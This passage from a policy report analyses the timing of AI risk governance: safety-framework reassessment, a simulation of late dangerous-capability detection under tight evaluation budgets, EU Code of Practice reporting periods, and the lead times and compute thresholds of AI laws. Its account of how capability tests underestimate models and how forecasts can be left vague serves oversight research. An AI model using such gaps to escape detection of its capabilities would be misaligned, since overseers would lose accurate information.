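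Anthropic's account changed within about two weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner explains, a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is done, so a company that waits for the benchmark makes its safety decision late.

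The policy allows for this by counting the threshold as met when Anthropic either observes or expects the doubling. This provides some margin because the company can act on a forecast before measurements confirm it. But outsiders can't check the forecast. According to Zinner, Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including forecasts for future models.

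### Other companies' policies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic describes them as broadly similar to that policy, but they could lead to different reassessment schedules. OpenAI sets one threshold for deployment and another for development, so it is natural to reassess when a model enters a new stage. That suits a company that releases models often, but a model that stays in service for two years could go a long time without a new stage to prompt a reassessment.

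*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of 12 companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Analysing and evaluating risks was the weakest area even for a hypothetical company that combined the best practice of all 12, which would have scored only 39% on it. The scores are for written policies, which may differ from what the companies do.

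Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. Such wording is a particular problem for timing. If a company promises to reassess "as appropriate" rather than, say, every six months, outsiders have no value of $I$ to use in the formula above, so they can't estimate the margin the company needs.

The EU code, by contrast, sets intervals of its own for the companies that sign it.

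### A model of late detection

An on-time assessment can still miss a dangerous capability if the test is too easy. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how this happens when testers run short of money. The simulation used Kwa and colleagues' data to predict AI ability every three months from 2025 to 2030, with task time horizons doubling roughly every seven months. In those data, a task that took a person twice as long typically cost twice as much to run.

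Bova defined a full evaluation as one with tasks ranging from those the model completes about 90% of the time to those it completes about 10% of the time. If the budget is too small, the testers drop the hardest tasks first. Let $b$ and $u$ be the lengths of the easiest and hardest tasks in the full test, counted in doublings, and let $f$ be the share of the full budget that the testers have. With costs doubling at each step, the hardest task they can still afford is $u'$, where

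$$2^{u'} = f\,2^{u} + (1-f)\,2^{b}$$

When the range of tasks is wide, the last term has little effect. Testers with half the budget then lose about one doubling from the top of the range, and testers with a tenth of the budget lose a little over three.

The simulated testers tried to detect when a model's 50% task time horizon passed $2^{20}$ seconds, about 291 hours of human work. They scored models in two ways. In the first, they fitted a curve to successes and failures at each task length, as METR does. In the second, which Bova considers closer to business as usual, they added up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight. Google DeepMind researchers have defined dangerous capability levels in a related way, as a share of chosen tasks that a model completes.

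The curve-fitting method detected the crossing promptly even with large budget cuts, but the weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. As the budget shrank, the weighted score detected the crossing later, and in a growing share of runs it never detected it, because a model could do well on every remaining task and still score below the danger line. Bova's measure of delay is the median among runs in which the crossing was detected, so it leaves out the worst outcomes, where it never was.

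These results probably overstate how well the curve-fitting method works. The simulation generated successes from the same kind of curve that the method then fitted, so the method had the right formula from the start. Bova also gave the curve a fixed slope, although the slopes in the data varied considerably, and assumed that the exponential trend would continue. METR's trouble with tasks above 16 hours suggests that the method would do worse in a real test with too few hard tasks. The model doesn't yet include the time testers need to learn how to get the best performance from a new system, which Bova lists as a possible extension.

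Still, the model accounts for late detection, which increases the margin a developer needs and isn't apparent from a testing schedule. If a developer tests every six months but its tests detect a capability three months late, the margin has to cover 12 months instead of nine, including three for the safeguard. At tenfold annual growth, the margin rises from 5.6 to 10.

### Gains after the assessment

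After a model has been assessed, people can improve its results without retraining it. They can ask it to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), or have it try many times and keep the best result (best-of-N). Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 10% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and the attacker can tell which exploits work. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who tries 20 times has a $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, chance of at least one success.

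Anthropic gave these two techniques as examples of what some of its early evaluations had lacked. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. Its 2023 policy had specified using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities. The 2024 version instead required testers to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries. This is a better standard for a threat assessment, but the expected effort changes as attackers' tools improve, so the test needs updating whenever they do.

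Changing the scaffold can make a larger difference than several months of progress. Switching scaffolds changed METR's rough estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by a factor of at least 2.7, equivalent to nearly ten months of growth at Kwa and colleagues' average rate. A developer that tested with the weaker scaffold could therefore have used up most of a one-year margin before finishing the assessment. This comparison doesn't show how quickly better scaffolds arrive.

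For a finished model, $G$ in the formula should describe improvements in tools and prompting, because its training compute no longer grows. Suppose that each year these improvements double the length of task that the example's model can complete. If the developer retests the model every six months with the best tools available and needs three months to add a safeguard, a margin of 1.7 is enough. If it tests only at release, the margin has to cover at least the two years of public service, so it rises to at least four. Anthropic's policy takes the safer course in one respect, since each Risk Report covers every model in public use on the coverage date, including old ones.

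If the developer published the weights, the margin on release day would have to cover every later improvement. At one doubling a year, ten years of improvements would amount to about a thousandfold increase.

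## Reporting expected dates of higher risk under the EU Code of Practice

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to estimate when they will have a model more dangerous than any they have now. They send the estimate and a description of the safeguards they would need by then to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI models.

### Whom the code covers

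The AI Act legally requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly risks of harm on a very large scale. Following the code is a voluntary way to show that they do. The code adds no obligations to those in the Act, according to European Commission questions and answers last updated in July 2026. Developers that don't sign it have to prove their compliance in some other way. For those that sign, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the code.

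The safety chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed. The Act still applies to them if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU, but they haven't promised to report when they expect their models to reach the next risk tier.

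During the code's first year, the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced, and can now fine developers. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify. It would probably question a signatory that left out its dates before fining it.

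The AI Office also plans to review the code at least every two years. The code came out in July 2025, so the first review is due by July 2027, the month training ends in the running example. The developer could write its plans under one version of the code and release the model under another.

### The periods in the code

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask signatories for two main documents: a framework that describes how the company manages risk across all its models, and a Model Report that explains why the risks from a particular model are acceptable. The table applies the main periods to the running example, assuming this is the developer's first model under the code.

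| What the developer does | Period in the code | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Approves its framework, with dates for the next risk tiers | within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release | early February 2027, if it notifies the Commission in early January |
| Reviews the framework | at least every 12 months after release, looking 12 months ahead | October 2028, looking to October 2029 |
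| Describes its development plans in the Model Report | the next six months | October 2027 to April 2028 |
| Updates the Model Report, if the model is among its most capable | at least every six months, with exceptions | April 2028, then every October and April |
| Secures the weights | until it publishes or securely deletes them, with one exemption | until October 2031 |

For each systemic risk that has tiers, Measure 1.1 requires the developer to estimate when it can reasonably foresee having a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The developer may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The code doesn't fix how far ahead the estimate must reach, so even a tier that seems ten years away needs a date. The estimate is for when the developer will have the model, which can be well before release. In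 the running example, that is July 2027, or earlier if the half-trained model already passes the tier.

This wording leaves a gap for safeguards with long lead times. A developer whose best model is in tier 1 has to estimate when it will reach tier 2, but it doesn't have to give a date for tier 3 until one of its models reaches tier 2. Suppose tier 3 requires the purpose-built security hardware from the earlier example, which takes 39 months to decide on and build. The developer might not have to estimate the tier 3 date until far fewer than 39 months remained. It would do better to estimate a date for every tier it has defined, even if the later dates are rough.

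When it reviews its framework, the developer considers how it expects to build, sell and use its models over the next 12 months (Measure 1.3). It has to review the framework sooner if, for example, a serious incident occurs or its safeguards are likely to become much less effective. Signatories also promise to keep the framework up to date, but without a deadline. In the example, if nothing prompts an earlier review, the forecast from February 2027 will be 20 months old when the developer reviews it in October 2028.

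The Model Report covers only the next six months. The developer uses it to describe its plans for developing the model further, how future models may differ, and what new safeguards it plans for them (Measure 7.3). If the developer updates the report every six months, a new plan starts when the previous one ends. But under Measure 7.6 the developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed, if a more capable model will be on sale in less than a month, or if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment. In the example, if the model didn't change after release, the October 2027 plan could end in April 2028 without a replacement.

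A developer whose model is exempt from the full assessment because it is no riskier than another model can lose that exemption if the comparison model turns out to be less safe than it seemed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies writing their own frameworks, then gives the developer six months to find another comparison model or complete the full assessment.

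Each Model Report describes foreseeable conditions under which the developer's argument for accepting the risk would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update the report early, so the conditions need to be specific enough for someone to tell when they are met. The developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, but if it is changing the model, it must finish updating the report before customers get the new version.

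Between updates, the developer relies on its safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, the margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that underestimate the model, safeguards that fail, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how many months it should cover, so the developer has to work these out from how often it tests and how long it takes to build safeguards. Measure 4.2 requires signatories to act before going ahead if a risk will foreseeably become unacceptable "soon", but the chapter doesn't define "soon". A sensible reading would be "before the developer could finish the safeguard".

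The duty to secure the weights can end much earlier than the table suggests. Commitment 6 exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. If the example's model is among the best when it comes out in October 2027 and open-weight models still trail by about four months, the exemption could apply from around February 2028, more than three and a half years before the developer deletes the weights. The exemption makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than one anyone can download. But a model that is less capable on average can still be more capable in a dangerous area, so a careful developer would compare the two models risk by risk before relaxing its security.

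The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a delay in noticing this also delays the report.

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
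| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The developer updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Code also sets time limits for documents. The AI Office gets the framework and any updated Model Report, both unredacted, within five business days of their approval. The first Model Report is due by release, although the office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer sends an interim version. A developer can delay outside evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases. It keeps incident records for at least five years and technical documentation for at least ten years after release. In the example, the developer keeps the technical documentation until at least October 2037, six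 years after the weights are gone.

### Writing an estimate

METR's template has a short form in which the developer gives, for each risk, the probability of passing its current highest tier within a chosen number of months, and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates for passing it. The 10th percentile is the date by which the developer sees a 10% chance of having such a model. The developer then gives its justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. METR (2025) kept the form unchanged in a November revision, which also added a second tier for cyberattacks. A model is in the first tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours, and in the second if it can do the same for problems that take 40 hours.

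Suppose the developer in the running example fills in the form in January 2027. Its best model is in the first tier and can solve 11-hour problems half the time.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Probability | 22% within 6 months |
| 10th percentile | 4 months (May 2027) |
| 50th percentile | 11 months (December 2027) |
| 90th percentile | 30 months (July 2029) |
| Justification | 40 hours is 1.9 doublings away, and the length of problem our models can solve has doubled every six months |
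| Assumptions | training keeps to its schedule; the trend in hacking problems continues |
| Uncertainties | the doubling time could be anywhere from 4 to 16 months; our tests may understate the model by a factor of 1.75 |

The median follows from the trend, since 1.9 doublings at six months each take about 11 months. If each doubling took 16 months, the model would arrive in 30 months. If each took four months and the tests also understated the current model by a factor of 1.75, it would arrive in about four months. The probability of each case can't be calculated this way, so the 10% or so assigned to the fast case is the developer's judgment, and the developer should record its reasons.

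Suppose a model in the second tier needs a safeguard that takes six months to decide on and build. A developer that starts today will finish the safeguard late if the model arrives within six months. Six months is between the 10th percentile (four months) and the 50th (11 months), so the chance of being late is between 10% and 50%.

A developer that wants a single probability that the safeguard will be late has to assume a shape for the distribution. The median is 2.75 times the 10th percentile, and the 90th percentile is 2.73 times the median, so a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical when measured in multiples instead of months, fits all three almost exactly. It gives a 22% chance of being late. The form lets the developer choose the number of months for its probability field, and the safeguard's lead time is a good choice because the probability is then the chance of being late.

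| Work starts | Safeguard ready | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| now | month 6 | 22% |
| in 3 months | month 9 | 40% |
| in 5 months | month 11 | 50% |

To have no more than a 10% chance of being late, the developer would need the safeguard by month 4 and should have started work on it two months ago. If it looked only at the median, it would think it had five months to spare.

Under the same estimate, a slower safeguard is much more likely to be late. The isolated data centre from the earlier example takes 21 months to decide on and build, which gives a 79% chance of being late. That chance rises to about 87% if training takes six months and the protection has to be in place before it starts, as METR's template requires for security in the second tier.

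A smooth curve can also mislead, because a company's capabilities rise in steps as it finishes new models. The developer in the example finishes training a model in July 2027, month 6. It might think that it will very likely pass the tier either in the last weeks of that training or not until the next model. The three percentiles could then stay the same while the chance of being late rose from 22% to 45%. The range from 10% to 50% holds whatever the curve's shape, so the developer should report it along with any single number.

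### Whether companies publish their dates

There is little public evidence about how signatories report these dates, because they don't have to publish their full frameworks. They only have to publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it (Measure 10.2). The date when a company expects its next dangerous model reveals part of its training schedule, so the company has an obvious reason to remove it.

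The evidence is clearest for OpenAI. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which serves as its public summary for the EU, defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, but gives no dates for reaching any of them. OpenAI may have given the AI Office dates in the full version. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and publishes no tiers for it. If the full version also lacks tiers for manipulation, this is a bigger departure from the code than a missing date, because manipulation is one of the four risks for which signatories must define measurable tiers.

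OpenAI's wording on updates is also looser than the code's. Signatories with leading models have to update their Model Reports at least every six months unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI promises only to decide every six months whether to update. The code lets a developer skip an update if it "will" release a more capable model in less than a month, while OpenAI lets itself skip one if it "plans" to. If the planned release is delayed, the old report stays in use for longer than the code is meant to allow.

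Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Any expected dates of higher risk that it reports to the AI Office would belong in the compliance framework or a confidential version of it, so their absence from the voluntary policy would be weak evidence that Anthropic hasn't reported them. Anthropic does make such forecasts, and it redacted some from METR's assessment of its progress.

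Google DeepMind also has reason to forecast, because it applies safeguards before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, its term for a dangerous threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025). To do this, it needs at least a rough idea of when the model will reach that level. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. If these count as risk tiers under the code, the company may have to change which threshold it forecasts a date for. This evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind has sent dates to the AI Office.

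Some gaps would be unsurprising because CSET considers the safety chapter's minimum standard to be far beyond current industry practice, and signatories could not be fined until August.

### Reasons to give vague or late dates

A company may have an incentive to report a later date. If it writes that it has a 10% chance of passing a tier within four months, the AI Office can ask why the safeguards aren't ready. The estimate is also evidence that the risk was foreseeable, which matters under Measure 4.2. A later date postpones those questions and the spending on safeguards. A company might want to give an early date to impress investors, but that motive is weaker in a confidential document.

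A vague estimate is even safer for the company. If the developer gave percentiles of one, 15 and 120 months, the estimate would satisfy the form and rarely be shown to be wrong. But any safeguard that takes from one to 15 months would have a "between 10% and 50%" chance of being late, so the AI Office couldn't use the estimate to tell an urgent project from one that can wait.

The code reduces these incentives somewhat. Signatories' information about future developments is confidential under the AI Act, and the AI Office accepts that it may change, so a developer shouldn't get into trouble merely for revising an honest estimate. A developer with a poor forecasting record should also need a larger safety margin, because the margin has to take account of how accurate similar assessments have been. But this works only if someone checks past forecasts against what happened. The AI Office could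 do it, since it receives every version of the framework.

Judging a company's forecasts would take a long time, because each company would give only a few estimates. A company that forecasts honestly should pass a tier before its 10th-percentile date about one time in ten. Passing early in two cases out of three would be suspicious, because the chance of at least two early passes is about 3% if the cases are independent. But they aren't fully independent, since one unexpectedly good model could pass the tiers for hacking and biology at the same time. Scores would also be useless if the company could redefine a tier after giving the date. Companies do change their definitions, as Anthropic has for automated research, so the AI Office would need to score each date against the definition that applied when the company gave it.

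### Pooling forecasts

Companies might be more candid if their forecasts were anonymous. In March 2026 the code's signatories, with the Forecasting Research Institute involved, discussed a proposal to pool their forecasts by anonymously answering questions twice a year. Participants raised concerns about the frequency and about compliance. The signatories could adopt such a scheme without changing the code, because Measure 1.1 already lets them use surveys and estimates produced with other developers.

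No decision appears to have followed. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a meeting on 17 July about other matters, including how developers can learn about risks from the way people use released models. This is somewhat relevant to the dates because signatories also promise to use their best efforts, after releasing a model, to gather information for estimating them (Measure 3.5).

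The best argument for pooling is that companies can consider their unreleased models, which outside panels usually can't. Pooling would also help smaller signatories without a forecasting team.

Each company would still need its own estimate alongside the pooled one, because its safeguards have to be ready when its own model arrives, and the industry median is a poor guide to that date. If companies saw the median before writing their own estimates, some would probably move towards it whether or not it fit their schedules, so it would be better for each to send its dates to the AI Office first.

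The wording of the pooled question would matter a great deal. Suppose five developers each have a 22% chance of passing a tier within six months. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them will is $1 - 0.78^5$, or 71%. Developers actually use similar methods and chips, so the true figure is probably lower, though it can't be below 22%. A company planning its own safeguards needs the chance that it will pass the tier itself, while a government preparing for the first dangerous model from anyone needs the chance that at least one company will, and would be badly misled by the average company's date.

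Anonymity is also hard to guarantee because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. If one answer is "two months" and everyone knows which company is about to finish a large training run, it is easy to guess who gave that answer. A neutral organization could collect the answers and publish only the median and a rough range. The AI Office would then learn less about any one company from the pooled answers, which is another reason to keep the individual estimates.

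The worry about frequency is reasonable, but twice a year is infrequent when a tier is close. In the example, the developer has an estimated 22% chance of passing the tier before the next six-monthly round. Quarterly rounds would reduce that chance to about 5%. The signatories could limit the extra work by answering every question twice a year and adding a round only for tiers whose 10th percentile falls before the next six-monthly round.

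## Planning laws and public defences around AI lead times

A company that signs the EU code can correct its expected dates whenever it reviews its framework. Legislators get fewer chances to make corrections, because amending a law can take as long as passing it did. They also have to decide when the law takes effect and which models it covers before most of those models exist.

A regulator can plan for this by working backwards from the day the rule is needed. The lead time of a law is

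$$W = A + B + N + V$$

where $A$ is the time to draft the law, $B$ the time to pass it, $N$ the time to staff an office and write detailed rules, and $V$ the notice companies get before the rules apply. Suppose legislators want independent audits in place when the running example's model is released in October 2027. If the four steps take four, eight, nine and six months, the total is 27 months and drafting has to begin in July 2025. That is 18 months before the developer decides to train the model. If the office hires its staff and writes its rules while companies are already preparing, the two steps overlap by up to six months, and drafting can begin in January 2026.

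### How long recent laws have taken

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The last column of the table shows how much longer the tasks AI can complete would get over the lead time if their length doubled every six months.

| Law | Counted from | Governor signed | In force | Months | Growth in task length |
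|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | introduction, January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 4-fold |
| RAISE Act | first passage, June 2025 | December 2025; amendments in March 2026 | January 2027 | about 19 | 9-fold |
| SB 315, main duties | Senate vote, May 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 7 | 2.2-fold |
| SB 315, audits | Senate vote, May 2026 | July 2026 | January 2028 | 19 | 9-fold |

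These totals are too short, because they leave out work done before the first date. SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Counting from SB 1047's introduction in February 2024, California took nearly two years. In New York, the delay came after the vote, when the governor negotiated changes that lawmakers didn't finish passing until March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client note by the law firm Wiley.

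The Illinois bill filed in January 2025 made only technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*, so counting from that date misleadingly makes Illinois look like the slowest of the three states. The Senate replaced the entire text in May 2026, and the legislature adopted the result eight days after the Senate's vote. Illinois could move this fast partly because it borrowed much of its law from the other two states, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out, so a legislature with no model to copy shouldn't plan on seven months.

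The audit requirement takes effect a year after the rest of the Illinois law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this gives developers time to build compliance programmes. Auditors also need time, because the law sets detailed competence requirements and screens them for conflicts of interest. A developer that first qualifies later has 90 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If the developer in the running example already qualifies, its model will have been on sale for three months when the audit requirement begins.

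A year's delay in requiring audits may be longer than necessary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois requires audits. But hiring an auditor is easier than completing an audit to a legal standard, so the two deadlines aren't quite comparable.

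The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, shows how a long notice period can weaken a strict law. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model, and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

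Even if Congress enacted the bill in January 2027, which is very unlikely, most of it would take effect in July 2028, nine months after the example model's release. If Congress enacted it in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, when the model would have only nine months of service left.

It makes sense to start the halting orders first, because an official can issue one without a large staff, whereas evaluators have to be hired before they can begin. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026), a commentary on a different proposal, likewise argues that a pre-release check by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has real force only if the centre can keep pace with every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster than building a private industry of assessors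 from scratch.

But 18 months is hard to justify for duties that need little preparation. California's incident reporting began three months after the governor signed SB 53, and a federal office could presumably set up a reporting form about as quickly. A better draft would give each duty its own starting date, based on how long it takes to prepare for.

The opposite approach is to set a very short deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. Lieu introduced it in July 2026, and it was still in committee in late November. The 90-day deadline reduces $N$ but not $B$, which in Congress is usually larger and less predictable.

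### What to fix in law and what to review later

A legislator can reasonably write a provision into law if it will still make sense after the law's lead time plus the time needed to amend it. Whistleblower protection and a duty to report serious incidents meet this standard. A list of required tests probably doesn't, because advances in models can make a test obsolete within a year.

Legal definitions need particular care because they can be out of date from the start. Lieu introduced the kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

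California dealt with part of this problem through a review clause. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can check it. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* already lists report due dates up to 2039.

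The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature still has to pass them. If the legislature acts on the January 2027 report as quickly as it passed SB 53, the new definition will take effect in January 2028. If the next update takes equally long, the definition in force in December 2028 will rest on evidence that is two years old. With compute growing fourfold a year, the largest training runs would by then use 16 times as much as when that evidence was gathered.

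New York's first review comes later. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a new office to publish a yearly report from January 2028, with any recommended updates to the law. But the financial regulator that houses the office can also write rules as needed, a broad power that California didn't give its own agency, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York can therefore fill in details without waiting for the legislature. It probably can't use a rule to change the definition of a frontier model, because the law itself sets that definition.

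Both states also get information between reviews. Large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose that schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to it. New York's version is better for a regulator that needs early warning, because a company can't decide on its own to report less often as its models become more dangerous.

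Legislators can also let a provision expire on a set date unless they renew it. A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An expiry date suits this kind of provision because the states get their powers back if Congress does nothing. It would be riskier for a safety duty, which would disappear if Congress couldn't agree on a replacement. By November, the sponsor of a successor bill was proposing to keep stronger state laws instead.

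### A compute threshold is a forecast

In December 2023, negotiators agreed on the EU's threshold for systemic risk, $10^{25}$ operations. At the time, outsiders believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 and very few other models exceeded it. The Commission gained the power to enforce the resulting duties 32 months later, so the negotiators were in effect forecasting that training compute would still separate the models worth regulating from the rest.

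That forecast can fail in two ways. As companies buy more chips, the threshold covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Better algorithms also let companies build equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI's estimate of the longest training run had algorithms improving threefold a year. At that rate, they would improve about 19-fold in 32 months. A model as capable as one at the threshold in December 2023 would then need only about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations by August 2026, far below the threshold.

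In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected how many AI models would exceed certain training compute thresholds. They estimated how much compute developers would use for training each year, used historical data to divide it among models of different sizes, and counted the models above each threshold. They expected 103 to 306 models above $10^{25}$ operations and 45 to 148 above $10^{26}$ by the end of 2028 (both ranges are 90% intervals).

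These projections can't be scored yet, but the starting point is roughly known. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over $10^{25}$ FLOP by June 2025. The count would have to grow by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.9 a year to reach Kumar and Manning's interval. Scoring will be difficult even in 2028, because many developers don't publish their training compute. The growth is also somewhat irregular. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting more out of later stages of training.

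The width of the interval matters to a regulator that has to hire staff. If overseeing a model takes a quarter of one official's time, 103 models need about 26 officials and 306 need about 77. A regulator that hires for the low end and gets the high end will have only about a third of the planned staff time for each model.

One remedy is to raise the compute threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. This is much quicker than amending the Act. California and New York wrote a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations into their laws, and the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act does the same, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

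Another remedy is a threshold that adjusts automatically. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. In their median forecast, it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a fairly steady workload. The kill switch bill instead sets its threshold at $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, along with a revenue test. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so this threshold rises too.

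The next table compares them using invented figures. Each year, the largest run grows fourfold and the computing that a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. In January 2027, $100 million buys $10^{26}$ operations.

| January | Largest run so far | Fixed line | One tenth of the largest run | $100 million of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{26}$ |
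| 2028 | $2 \times 10^{27}$ | $10^{26}$ | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 2029 | $8 \times 10^{27}$ | $10^{26}$ | $8 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ |

A model trained with $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations is above all three lines in January 2027. If the law compared it with the newest training runs, it would fall below the moving line a year later, even though it is no less dangerous. A regulator could avoid this by judging each model against the line in force when its training began.

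The moving line has a worse problem, which is that a developer can't know whether it will be covered without knowing the size of its rivals' largest run, and they may keep that secret. This conflicts with two of the tests California set for its own definitions, which are that developers can tell early whether they are covered and that outsiders can check. A fixed number that an agency revises every year is less elegant but easier to obey. The dollar line rises too slowly in this example to keep the number of covered models steady, and companies may disagree about which cloud prices to use.

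None of these thresholds measures danger, so a regulator still needs a way to reach a small model with a dangerous ability. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below $10^{25}$ operations as posing systemic risk. California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. Judging by SB 53, that legislation would take about a year.

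### How capabilities spread after they first appear

A dangerous ability usually appears first in an expensive model that only one or two companies have, and others catch up later. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain that cheaper computing and better algorithms allow more people to afford to train a model of a given ability, and also allow the companies with the largest budgets to develop new abilities. Regulators can therefore often see a threat in the most advanced models some time before it becomes common.

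Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that needs $1 million of AI use today would need about $77,000 of it in a year and about $5,900 in two. Costs can fall faster on particular tasks. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

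Companies filter and monitor use of the models they serve, even when access is cheap, so the date an open-weight equivalent is released often matters more for misuse than the date access becomes cheap. The average lag of about four months gives a rough idea of when to expect that release.

Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). As an ability becomes cheaper, keeping it from everyone who might misuse it would require increasingly intrusive control over computing and research. Toner therefore argues for treating an ability's first appearance at the frontier as a warning and using the time before it spreads to strengthen society's defences.

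The proposal works only if the defences can be ready within the buffer. Suppose the example's model is the first that can break into common hospital software without human help. Staff start using it in July 2027, customers get it in October, and an open-weight equivalent appears in February 2028, so the buffer is seven months. If a health authority takes one month to decide what to do and six to get hospitals to fix their software, it will finish just in time, but only if it learns of the model's ability in July.

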